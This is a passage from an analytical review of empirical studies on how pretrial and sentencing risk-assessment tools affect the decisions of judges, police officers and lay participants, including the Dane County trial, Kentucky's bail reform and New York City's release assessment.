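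The score reduced the overall detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%, but it widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Green and Chen simulated a case in which the score altered only people's forecasts, and detention rates stayed about the same. The change in how people weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which lowered the overall rate and widened the racial gap.

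Someone who thinks bail should depend mainly on risk could reasonably welcome this result. More people stayed out of jail, and in the simulation the change in weighing also brought decisions closer to what defendants actually did. Green and Chen object that the weight given to risk is a matter of public policy, and that here it changed without anybody deciding that it should. Their objection holds even for someone who likes the outcome, because a court that buys a forecasting tool can change that weight without public debate. If a legislature wanted judges to care more about risk, it could say so in a statute, and voters could argue about it.

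The researchers ran a parallel experiment in which 1,100 people approved or rejected government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score reduced the perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% on average, yet rejections hardly changed. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants who saw the score would reject 18.8% of applicants, compared with 8.7% for those who did not. If the score had affected only the forecasts, rejections would have fallen by about seven percentage points. Participants' greater caution cancelled the benefit that better forecasts should have brought to poor applicants.

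Participants in both experiments seemed unaware of the change. Those who had seen scores gave risk more weight in their decisions, but afterwards they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Similarly, a judge could sincerely say that the score is only one factor among many, while it changes how she treats the others. This loss of autonomy differs from rubber-stamping. The judge still makes her own decision, but the score has changed her priorities without her noticing, so she can't consider whether it should have.

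The result may be unreliable because the researchers used other people's average estimates of risk in place of the risk each decision-maker perceived, which they did not measure. People who did not see a score probably disagreed more about each defendant than people who did. The average would then be a poorer guide to what any one of them believed, and their decisions would look less sensitive to risk than they were. The researchers also paid the estimators, but not the decision-makers, a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus led estimators to rely more on the score, decision-makers in the loans experiment may have continued to see applicants as riskier than the estimates suggested. They would then look more cautious even if their priorities had not changed.

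Green and Chen report that their data rule out another explanation, that the scores made people more confident in their estimates. The experiment is good evidence that a better forecast need not lead to a matching change in decisions, but weaker evidence about how much of the mismatch comes from a change in goals.

### Police officers and judges

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock tool, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, that gave advice on sealing off the area around a crime. The officers considered a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The researchers varied whether the advice matched the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation.

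Officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their own judgement, but did not simply give way when it contradicted them. The researchers found selective adherence and no sign of automation bias. In his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, Selten (2021) called this pattern confirmation bias.

Whether these officers were biased depends on what they had reason to believe. They had experience in the field, while the tool was unfamiliar and had no track record, so an officer may have been sensible to doubt it when it contradicted her. Because the crimes were hypothetical, there was no actual escape route against which to check her judgment.

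Selective adherence has a drawback even when it is reasonable. An officer can catch a tool's mistake if it conflicts with what she knows, but she is unlikely to catch one that she shares. Suppose she assumes that burglars in her town always come from a particular estate, and a tool built on past arrests also identifies that estate. Her assumption and the tool's result will seem to confirm each other, although officers may have made those arrests because they held the same assumption.

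Explanations did not help much. Selten and colleagues found they had no effect on officers' trust in the advice. A later experiment on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared retired police officers with members of the public and gave them explanations as text, pictures or both. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. No version helped either group develop appropriate trust, which means relying on a system only as far as it deserves. An explanation that makes people trust a tool more without helping them spot its errors could leave them worse off.

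The most relevant experiment for judges is *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019), in which 340 American judges sentenced a fictional defendant. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

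An average across all defendants, regardless of wealth, could have hidden this shift against poor defendants because the two changes went in opposite directions.

The experiment does not establish why judges reacted in this way, because it compared their decisions without measuring how risky they thought the defendant was. Green and Chen later tried to solve this problem. One possible explanation is that the risk assessment shifted judges' attention from blame to reoffending. A judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a reason for leniency, because the defendant has had fewer chances in life, but it may concern her when she thinks about reoffending, because he has no job or stable home to go back to. If this explanation is right, the tool changed which goal the judges were pursuing, as may also have happened with the members of the public who decided on bail.

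The police officers appear more resistant to unwelcome advice than the members of the public who moved more than halfway to a score, but the difference may come from the task as much as from the profession. The officers were doing something close to their own job, while the members of the public were estimating a stranger's chance of arrest, about which they knew almost nothing. In the Florida experiment, members of the public also usually stuck to their first answer, as the officers tended to.

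For both the judges and the members of the public, the effect of the same kind of information depended on whom it was about. Professional training evidently does not prevent this. Training may not make people better at using advice either, since Green and Chen cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay participants by arguing that judges already differ in their experience of such tools and in their attitudes to jail, which would confuse the comparison. That isn't a strong reason, because researchers can also randomly assign judges to groups, as Skeem and colleagues did. A more persuasive reason is that hundreds of people will take part in an online study within a week for a few dollars each, while few courts could spare that many judges.

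### How far the results carry over to real decisions

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a score can change people's decisions, but they are poor evidence of how often it does so at work. The researchers chose the facts, presented them in the same order each time and left out most of what might distract a reader. Real judges receive police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments, which may contradict one another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people in experiments may therefore predict better than they would in a courtroom. A judge who has to work through all that material might find a score more useful, or might barely notice it.

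Participants in Green and Chen's 2021 study took about 19 minutes to complete the whole experiment, including the instructions and two surveys. This speed is less of a problem than it seems, because American judges also often decide bail in a few minutes. However, each participant did the experiment only once, whereas a judge who uses the same tool for five years may learn where it goes wrong, or stop reading anything except the score.

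The participants also had no colleagues to consult and no defendant to look at, and nobody would hold them responsible for the outcome. That responsibility could make judges rely on the tool more or less. A judge who fears that a defendant will kill someone if released may detain him despite a low score. She may also release him because she could cite the low score if she were later blamed. Or she might follow every high score and ignore the low ones, in which case the tool would put more people in jail even if its forecasts were accurate.

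## What happened to judges' decisions when tools or rules were introduced

Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA at real bail hearings, where judges could face blame for a bad release. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first such trial of a risk score's effect on judges, although researchers in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

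### The Dane County trial

A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, while in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without the printout. Prosecutors could not influence which group a case went into because only the clerk knew which number came next.

Judges mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant who signs a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. The recommendation came from the county's own version of the release conditions matrix. Judges could also learn things that were not in the tool's data. They had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

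Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared decisions with recommendations in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Their counts give these figures:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
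| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Signature bonds granted | 705 | 705 |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in these counts 70% is how often judges agreed with the tool without seeing its output. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The printout changed between 6 and 55 of every 100 decisions, by the method used earlier for the two invented police forces. The higher figure is very unlikely because it would mean that judges abandoned the tool's answer almost as often as they adopted it.

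Imai and colleagues report that the printout had little average effect on judges' decisions. Judges granted 705 signature bonds in the cases where they received it and 705 in the cases where they did not. But judges who received the printout set cash bail more often when it recommended cash bail and less often when it did not, and the two changes cancelled out in the overall use of cash bail.

The full 30 months of data show the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls the changes statistically significant but modest. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. Although the tool changed the average decision little, it made decisions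 more alike. In the first-year data, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that bail types and amounts varied less among cases with a printout, and it describes this effect as strong.

The printout may also have affected men and women differently. By Imai and colleagues' counts, 79% of women received a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. The gap between the sexes more than doubled, even though the PSA does not use gender. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the data include only 400 women. If the effect is real, it isn't obviously an improvement, because judges appeared to become more lenient towards women at every level of risk. Imai and colleagues found no discernible difference by race.

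### Whether the decisions got better

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or can demand cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second kind directly because of the selective label problem described earlier, but random assignment lets them measure how the total number of errors changed.

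Let M be the share of all defendants who received a signature bond and then misbehaved, and B the share who received one and behaved. Let p be the share of all defendants who would misbehave on a signature bond, which is unknown. The defendants who faced cash bail unnecessarily are all those who would have behaved (1 − p), minus those who received a signature bond and did behave (B). So:

errors = M + (1 − p) − B

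Because the case number decided who got the printout, p should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. When researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's, p disappears:

change in errors = change in M − change in B

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crime, M was 21.3% with the printout and 22.4% without it, while B was 53.1% with it and 52.4% without it. Errors were therefore a little under two percentage points lower with the printout, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated records, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

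The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision, which would be false if a judge read a high score aloud as a warning. Both analyses also leave out conditions such as drug testing and monitoring, so they would not detect cases where a judge responded to a high score by adding supervision instead of bail.

Danser and colleagues found that 28% of defendants in the printout group and 27% in the other group were arrested for or charged with a new crime, a difference they attribute to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. They tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that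 only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not if the judge set bail. Imai and colleagues had estimated a comparable figure of about 13% for missed court dates, using the first year's data.

If either estimate is roughly right, even a judge with perfect forecasts could not have prevented much misconduct by setting bail differently. The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA did not make Dane County safer, but the crime figures are a poor measure of how much the tool influenced judges.

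### How far one county's result applies elsewhere

Accounts of the trial differ on how many people made the decisions. Imai and colleagues refer to "the judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the recommendation. Danser and colleagues and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refer to "Commissioners", the judicial officers who hold first hearings in the county. More than one person probably made the decisions, since the council oversaw the study locally and the statisticians may have used "the judge" as a name for the role.

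The number of commissioners matters because 1,891 cases provide plenty of information about how defendants differ but not about how judges differ. If a few commissioners heard nearly all the cases, the trial measured how those few responded to the PSA. A judge elsewhere may trust scores more, or be more afraid of releasing someone who commits a murder.

The county was also unusual. Greiner and colleagues describe officials who were open to evaluation and already wanted to reduce the reach of the criminal justice system. Wisconsin has no bail bond industry, so defendants there cannot pay a company to post bail for them. The same people decided both groups of cases, so they might have picked up the tool's approach and used it even in cases without a printout. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected decisions in another and report evidence against this.

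### Kentucky: adding a recommendation to an existing score

The Dane County printout contained a prediction, a recommendation and a criminal history, and the prosecutor and defence lawyer could see it too. The trial cannot show which part of the printout changed decisions, or whether the lawyers' arguments did.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, but only for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The way the scores were calculated did not change.

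Albright compares two theories. If recommendations affect judges only by providing information about a defendant's risk, the new recommendations should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk predictions. If recommendations also change what a judge stands to lose from a decision, judges should have become more lenient towards defendants with low and moderate scores.

Albright used defendants with high scores, who received no recommendation, to estimate how decisions about other defendants would have changed without one. Comparing decisions before and after June 2011 would not have isolated the effect of the recommendation, because judges might have been growing more lenient towards everyone. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

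| Defendants for whom judges set no money bail | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate score | 25% | 38% | +13 points |
| High score | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

effect of the recommendation = 13 − 1 = 12 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the recommendation both groups would have changed by the same amount. Albright found no sign that the two groups were diverging before June 2011.

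She also compared defendants just below the cut-off for a high score with defendants just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, but only those below the cut-off received the recommendation. Other things differed at the cut-off too, presumably including the word "high" on the report, but those differences had existed before June 2011. She therefore subtracted the gap in bail decisions at the cut-off before the reform from the gap after it. For example, if the gap had grown from 5 points to 15, the recommendation would account for 10 points.

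Both methods gave similar results. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50%, which amounted to 10 to 15 percentage points across all defendants with low and moderate scores. The effect remained significant when Albright adjusted cautiously for other possible explanations.

In 2018, before Albright's study, Megan Stevenson compared trends before and after the same reform and found that its early effect faded. Albright's data end in 2013, so her estimate may describe judges' behaviour while the policy was still fairly new. Judges who followed the recommendations at first may have later returned to their old habits.

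### Why a recommendation might make leniency easier

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame. If a judge sets no money bail and the defendant then commits a violent crime, the judge gets all the blame unless a recommendation supported her decision. In that case, she can point out that she followed the state's advice, and some of the blame moves to the legislature that designed it. A judge who departs from the advice may get more blame than if there had been no recommendation.

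A simplified version of her model shows how this can change decisions without changing anyone's view of the risk. A judge releases a defendant without money bail when:

p × c < d

Here p is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct, c is how bad it would be for her if misconduct followed a lenient decision, and d is how bad she considers keeping the defendant in jail. Suppose d is 3 and c is 10. The judge is lenient whenever p is below d/c, or 30%. If a recommendation reduces c to 7.5, that threshold rises to 40%. A defendant she sees as a 35% risk now goes home without paying, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

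Green and Chen reported a similar change in their online experiment, where scores altered how much weight people gave to risk. But Albright's theory depends on the fact that the Kentucky judges had something personal to lose, and the participants in the experiment did not.

Her results are consistent with this theory but do not prove it, because she did not measure judges' fear of blame. Some judges might have seen the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted and followed it out of respect for the law. Others might have barely looked at the risk score until a recommendation drew their attention to it. In that case, the score would explain part of the change in their decisions, even though they already had it before June 2011. Greater attention to scores might also have made judges harsher towards high-risk defendants, which would exaggerate the measured effect on the others.

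If Albright is right, the effect on a judge's autonomy is mixed. A judge who had long wanted to release more people but feared bad publicity could now do what she thought best, though she no longer had to answer for the decision alone. That protection could also encourage judges to be harsher if the recommendation were for detention or cash bail. Kentucky's legislature recommended only leniency, whereas Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail in about a third of cases, and judges who saw that recommendation set cash bail more often.

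Albright points out that most studies of the effect of an "algorithm" combine the effects of predictions and recommendations. A county that adopts a new tool usually adopts a new matrix with it, so a change in release rates may result more from the choices of the committee that wrote the matrix than from the accuracy of the scores.

### Racial gaps under the same recommendation

In Kentucky, defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants did. Albright found that differences between judges caused most of this gap. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

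This can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In an invented example, Judge A hears the cases of 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the recommendation makes her 20 percentage points more lenient towards both groups. Judge B hears the cases of 50 white and 50 Black defendants, and the recommendation makes him 5 points more lenient towards both. Across the two courts, leniency rises by about 15 points for white defendants but only 7.5 for Black defendants, because most of the Black defendants appear before Judge B.

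Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism. Her data fit this explanation but can't rule out others, such as differences in local jail space or in how well courts explained the reform. Checking each judge separately for unequal treatment would not reveal the gap. A state that introduces the same recommendation everywhere can widen racial differences simply because some courts follow it and others do not.

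### Virginia: sentencing

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. In a 2024 study, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores affected sentences but that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in Virginia tended to be more lenient than the tool advised when defendants were young. Marital status and employment were also associated with leniency, while being Black was associated with longer sentences. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright attributes the racial gap mainly to differences between courts.

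Many judges think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, so those who were lenient towards young defendants were probably pursuing an aim that the tool left out. Their leniency was not necessarily a mistake about risk. It is harder to find a legitimate aim that would explain the longer sentences for Black defendants, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the judges' own bias may be responsible.

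Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert offenders from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate is tentative because it assumes the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

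The tool's influence in Virginia fell over time, as the reform's effect had in Kentucky. Judges may have returned to their habits once the novelty wore off, or learned from experience which scores to doubt. The decline is compatible with both explanations, which have different implications for autonomy. It also suggests that an evaluation from a tool's first year or two may overstate its lasting influence.

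### What the studies show together

In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the main result of this meta-analysis as an odds ratio of 0.63, meaning that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool than without one. If 40 of every 100 people went to jail or prison without a tool, this would correspond to about 30 of every 100 with one.

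Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but incarcerating ten fewer people out of every 100 would matter a great deal to a county jail. The more serious problem is that the figure may be wrong, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. The same review found an odds ratio of 0.85 for reoffending, which would reduce a rate of 30% to about 27%.

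Around the time Dane County introduced the PSA, it also brought defendants to court sooner after arrest, sent more text message reminders for hearings, tested people for drugs less often and replaced some arrests with citations. An observational study comparing jail numbers or missed court dates before and after the PSA would have counted some of the effects of these other changes as effects of the PSA. The trial avoided this mistake because the changes applied to both the odd-numbered and the even-numbered cases it compared.

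The evidence on race has similar weaknesses. Spencer Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but it also found few high-quality studies. The review therefore does not disprove the more specific results from Kentucky and Virginia.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools have so far had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This fits the Dane County trial, but Albright's study of Kentucky, which they do not cite, found a 50% increase in lenient decisions. The difference may be due to what each place introduced. Dane County added a whole package to a system in which judges already granted signature bonds in three-quarters of cases, so they had less room to become more lenient. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature and only favored leniency.

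### Whether automation bias is still a worry

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias, since the average effects are small, judges often override the tools, and the influence of Virginia's tool declined. They are right that judges in the courts studied are unlikely to defer to the tools wholesale. In Dane County, judges who were shown a recommendation for cash bail rejected it in 162 of 335 cases.

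A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still follow others that she had good reason to doubt. The average effect is an especially poor guide to how a tool influences judges' decisions. If a tool leads a judge to jail one harmless man and release one dangerous man, the number of people in jail stays the same, but both decisions are worse.

In Dane County, the printout shifted decisions in both directions, and the shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Judges set cash bail for 173 of the 335 defendants for whom the printout recommended it, roughly 28 more than they would have at the rate they used without the printout. Among defendants for whom it recommended a signature bond, roughly 21 fewer faced cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than they did if they had always followed the PSA's recommendations.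 Some of the 28 may therefore have been people the judge would rightly have released without the printout. Others may have had records that gave the judge good reason to be stricter, and the trial's averages cannot separate the two groups.

The unchanged error rate also does not show whether there was automation bias, because the printout could have corrected some mistakes and caused an equal number of new ones. To test for automation bias directly, researchers need cases in which the tool's output is wrong and the judge could have discovered the error.

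Albright describes a 2012 study in which Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl looked at cases where someone had made an arithmetic mistake in calculating the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were too high or too low as a result still affected the sentence. These guidelines were simpler than a modern risk assessment tool, and a judge could in principle have caught the mistake by redoing the arithmetic.

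## How often courts and prisons depart from the tool, and how well they do

Few courts have run a randomised trial like Dane County's, but many record both what the tool recommended and what the judge decided. Decisions that depart from the tool are called overrides, and they can go upwards (harsher or more protective) or downwards. Researchers can use the records to count overrides, but it is much harder to work out whether those overrides were wise.

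### New York City

Before a first court hearing in New York City, staff interview people in the courthouse cells and use seven facts to score each person from 0 to 25. A higher score means the person is more likely to attend court, the reverse of the PSA's scale. The judge and the lawyers on both sides then receive one of three recommendations: release without conditions, consider all options, or do not release without conditions. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a John Jay College report, compared the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

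| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judges followed that recommendation | Judges followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases, judges rejected 70% of the recommendations to release someone without conditions, but only 4% of the recommendations against it. They set bail or ordered detention for 41% of the people the tool recommended for release, and put another 29% under supervision. They had followed the tool more often in early 2020, when they released 44% of such people without conditions.

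New York law makes many of these overrides hard to defend. A judge must decide what will reasonably ensure that a person returns to court, and may not set bail because the person seems dangerous. Goh and colleagues cite research in which people released on violent felony charges were more likely to return than people facing other charges. But since 2022 the law has also required judges to consider, in every case, any history of using or possessing guns. Judges followed 48% of the recommendations for release in violent felony assault cases and 11% in gun cases. They may have been considering public safety despite the law.

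Agreement with the tool also varied by courthouse, although the tool and the law were the same. When the tool recommended release for someone charged with a nonviolent felony, judges in the Bronx agreed 72% of the time, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island agreed about 40% of the time.

The tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that advice for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants. Differences in charges, criminal record, housing and other recorded facts accounted for about half of the gap between Black and white defendants, leaving nine percentage points unexplained.

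Goh and colleagues conclude that judges gave too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. They may be right, but their analysis did not hold the score constant. The tool recommends release for everyone who scores from 19 to 25, and a person with an old warrant is likely to score nearer 19. A judge who treats that person more cautiously may be responding to a real difference in risk. But this doesn't explain judges' caution towards people with a perfect score. Judges released without conditions only 39% of those who faced a violent felony charge, although 96% of all released people with a perfect score attended every court date.

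These rates measure how often decisions matched the recommendation, not how much it influenced them. Goh and colleagues point out that judges may not have looked at the recommendation, whether or not their decisions matched it.

### Counting overrides elsewhere

In New York, judges were mostly harsher than the tool. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found what looks like the opposite in a large county in the south-eastern United States. Among 8,486 people who had PSA scores in 2017 and 2018, judges followed the tool's recommendation in 53% of cases. When they departed from it, they released the person 91% of the time.

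But the recommendation came from a pretrial services officer, and officers recommended detention for 78% of people. The county's release conditions matrix contains no recommendation to detain anyone. Officers added the detention recommendations themselves, even for most people with the lowest possible risk score for missing court. A judge who released one of those people was overriding the officer and probably agreeing with the tool.

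Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) studied a different tool, also in a large south-eastern county, and found that judges often made more punitive decisions than it recommended, frequently adding a financial condition. They found little sign that detention became shorter or release without payment more common after the county adopted the tool. According to Bechtel and colleagues, judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in fewer than half of the cases.

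The number of overrides in each direction also depends on how often the tool gives each kind of advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, out of every 100 defendants the judges detained about ten against its advice and released eight or nine against its advice.

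### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, which is the selective label problem described earlier. Court records can therefore show that a downward override was a mistake, but not that an upward one was. Judges learn from the same one-sided evidence, which may be one reason they keep making upward overrides.

The New York figures have this problem too. Among people whom the tool recommended for release and who did go free before trial, 90% attended every court date. Goh and colleagues take this as evidence that judges set bail for many people who would have returned to court anyway. But judges chose whom to release, and may have kept the less reliable people in jail. Some of those who went free may also have returned because they were under supervision or had money at stake.

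Assigning cases to judges at random is one way around the problem. Suppose a court randomly divides people with low risk scores among three judges.

| | Share of low-scoring defendants released | Share of those released who missed court or were arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 10% |
| Judge B | 90% | 11% |
| Judge C | 100% | 12% |

The three judges saw similar people because cases were assigned at random. Judge C released everyone, so her 12% is a fair estimate of the rate Judge A would have had if he had released everyone too. Without Judge C, a researcher could draw a line through the results for A and B and extend it to a 100% release rate, which also gives 12%. Extending the line is a guess, but a safer one when several judges already release nearly everyone.

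Random assignment does not solve the omitted payoff problem, because judges may still have aims besides preventing misconduct. Researchers therefore prefer to study bail where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied such a place, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The 62 judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges more or less by chance. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation, and could override the recommendation for any reason. The judges paid some attention to it, since release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

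A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of override tests her forecasting. To isolate it, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

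If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order will have a difference of zero. A difference above zero means she would have done better to follow the tool's ranking. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers estimate how those people would have behaved by extending the line, as in the invented example.

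Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues have since published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, with the same main findings.

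Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or gave more weight to serious crimes. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group. It is therefore unlikely that most of the judges were good forecasters who cared about a particular kind of misconduct.

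The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be below half. The claim also implies, oddly, that the defendants judges jailed were much less risky than those they released. About 16% of released defendants missed court or got arrested, while the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be true, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of about 9%.

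Judges may have done worse than a coin flip, but that conclusion rests on the weakest part of the method. Only about a sixth of all defendants were jailed, so an error of one percentage point in the estimate for all defendants would change the estimate for jailed defendants by about six points. The researchers report a standard error of one point. The evidence that judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger.

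The study also counts people as detained if they could not pay their bail. The data may therefore include defendants as people the judge chose to jail, even though the judge expected them to pay and go home.

### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably estimate how good each judge was, so they compared two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. A judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would be in the stronger group, so the comparison only roughly separates good judges from bad ones.

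The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they used the recorded facts similarly. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than expected from the risk score alone, although the score already took this into account.

To find out what the groups did differently, the researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from the recorded facts alone. Following the two models would have produced almost the same misconduct rates. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have improved by consistently doing what they usually did.

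Stronger judges used informative facts that were missing from the tool's data (U), while weaker judges added noise. The city is a good place to study this because judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that the researchers could also read. The report included details that the algorithm ignored.

| Detail in the report | Weaker judges, compared with stronger ones | Useful for predicting misconduct? |
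|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | Less likely to release | Not particularly |
| No telephone number | Less likely to release | Not particularly |
| Charge of violence against an adult | More likely to release | Yes |
| Officer noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others | More likely to release | Yes |

Weaker judges also seem to have reacted to bad news unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Some judges heard a case in which a person had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. Misconduct rates did not detectably improve. Release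 rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that judges were reacting to a scare more than learning from the case.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. The survey was small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but their answers fit the records. Weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

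The stronger judges' success has a second possible explanation, because the study treats each decision as either release or detention. If a judge sends a man to drug treatment and he then stays out of trouble, she looks like a good forecaster, when she may instead have changed his behavior. Both skills are useful, but only skill at forecasting is a reason to trust her over the tool's ranking.

Years on the bench, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The researchers tested several background characteristics and only this one was statistically significant, so the result could be chance. A court would therefore have trouble deciding in advance which judges to trust with overrides.

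Other research supports the general picture but not the exact figure of 90%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which also used random assignment. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too ready to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to jail low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, a machine-learning model could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

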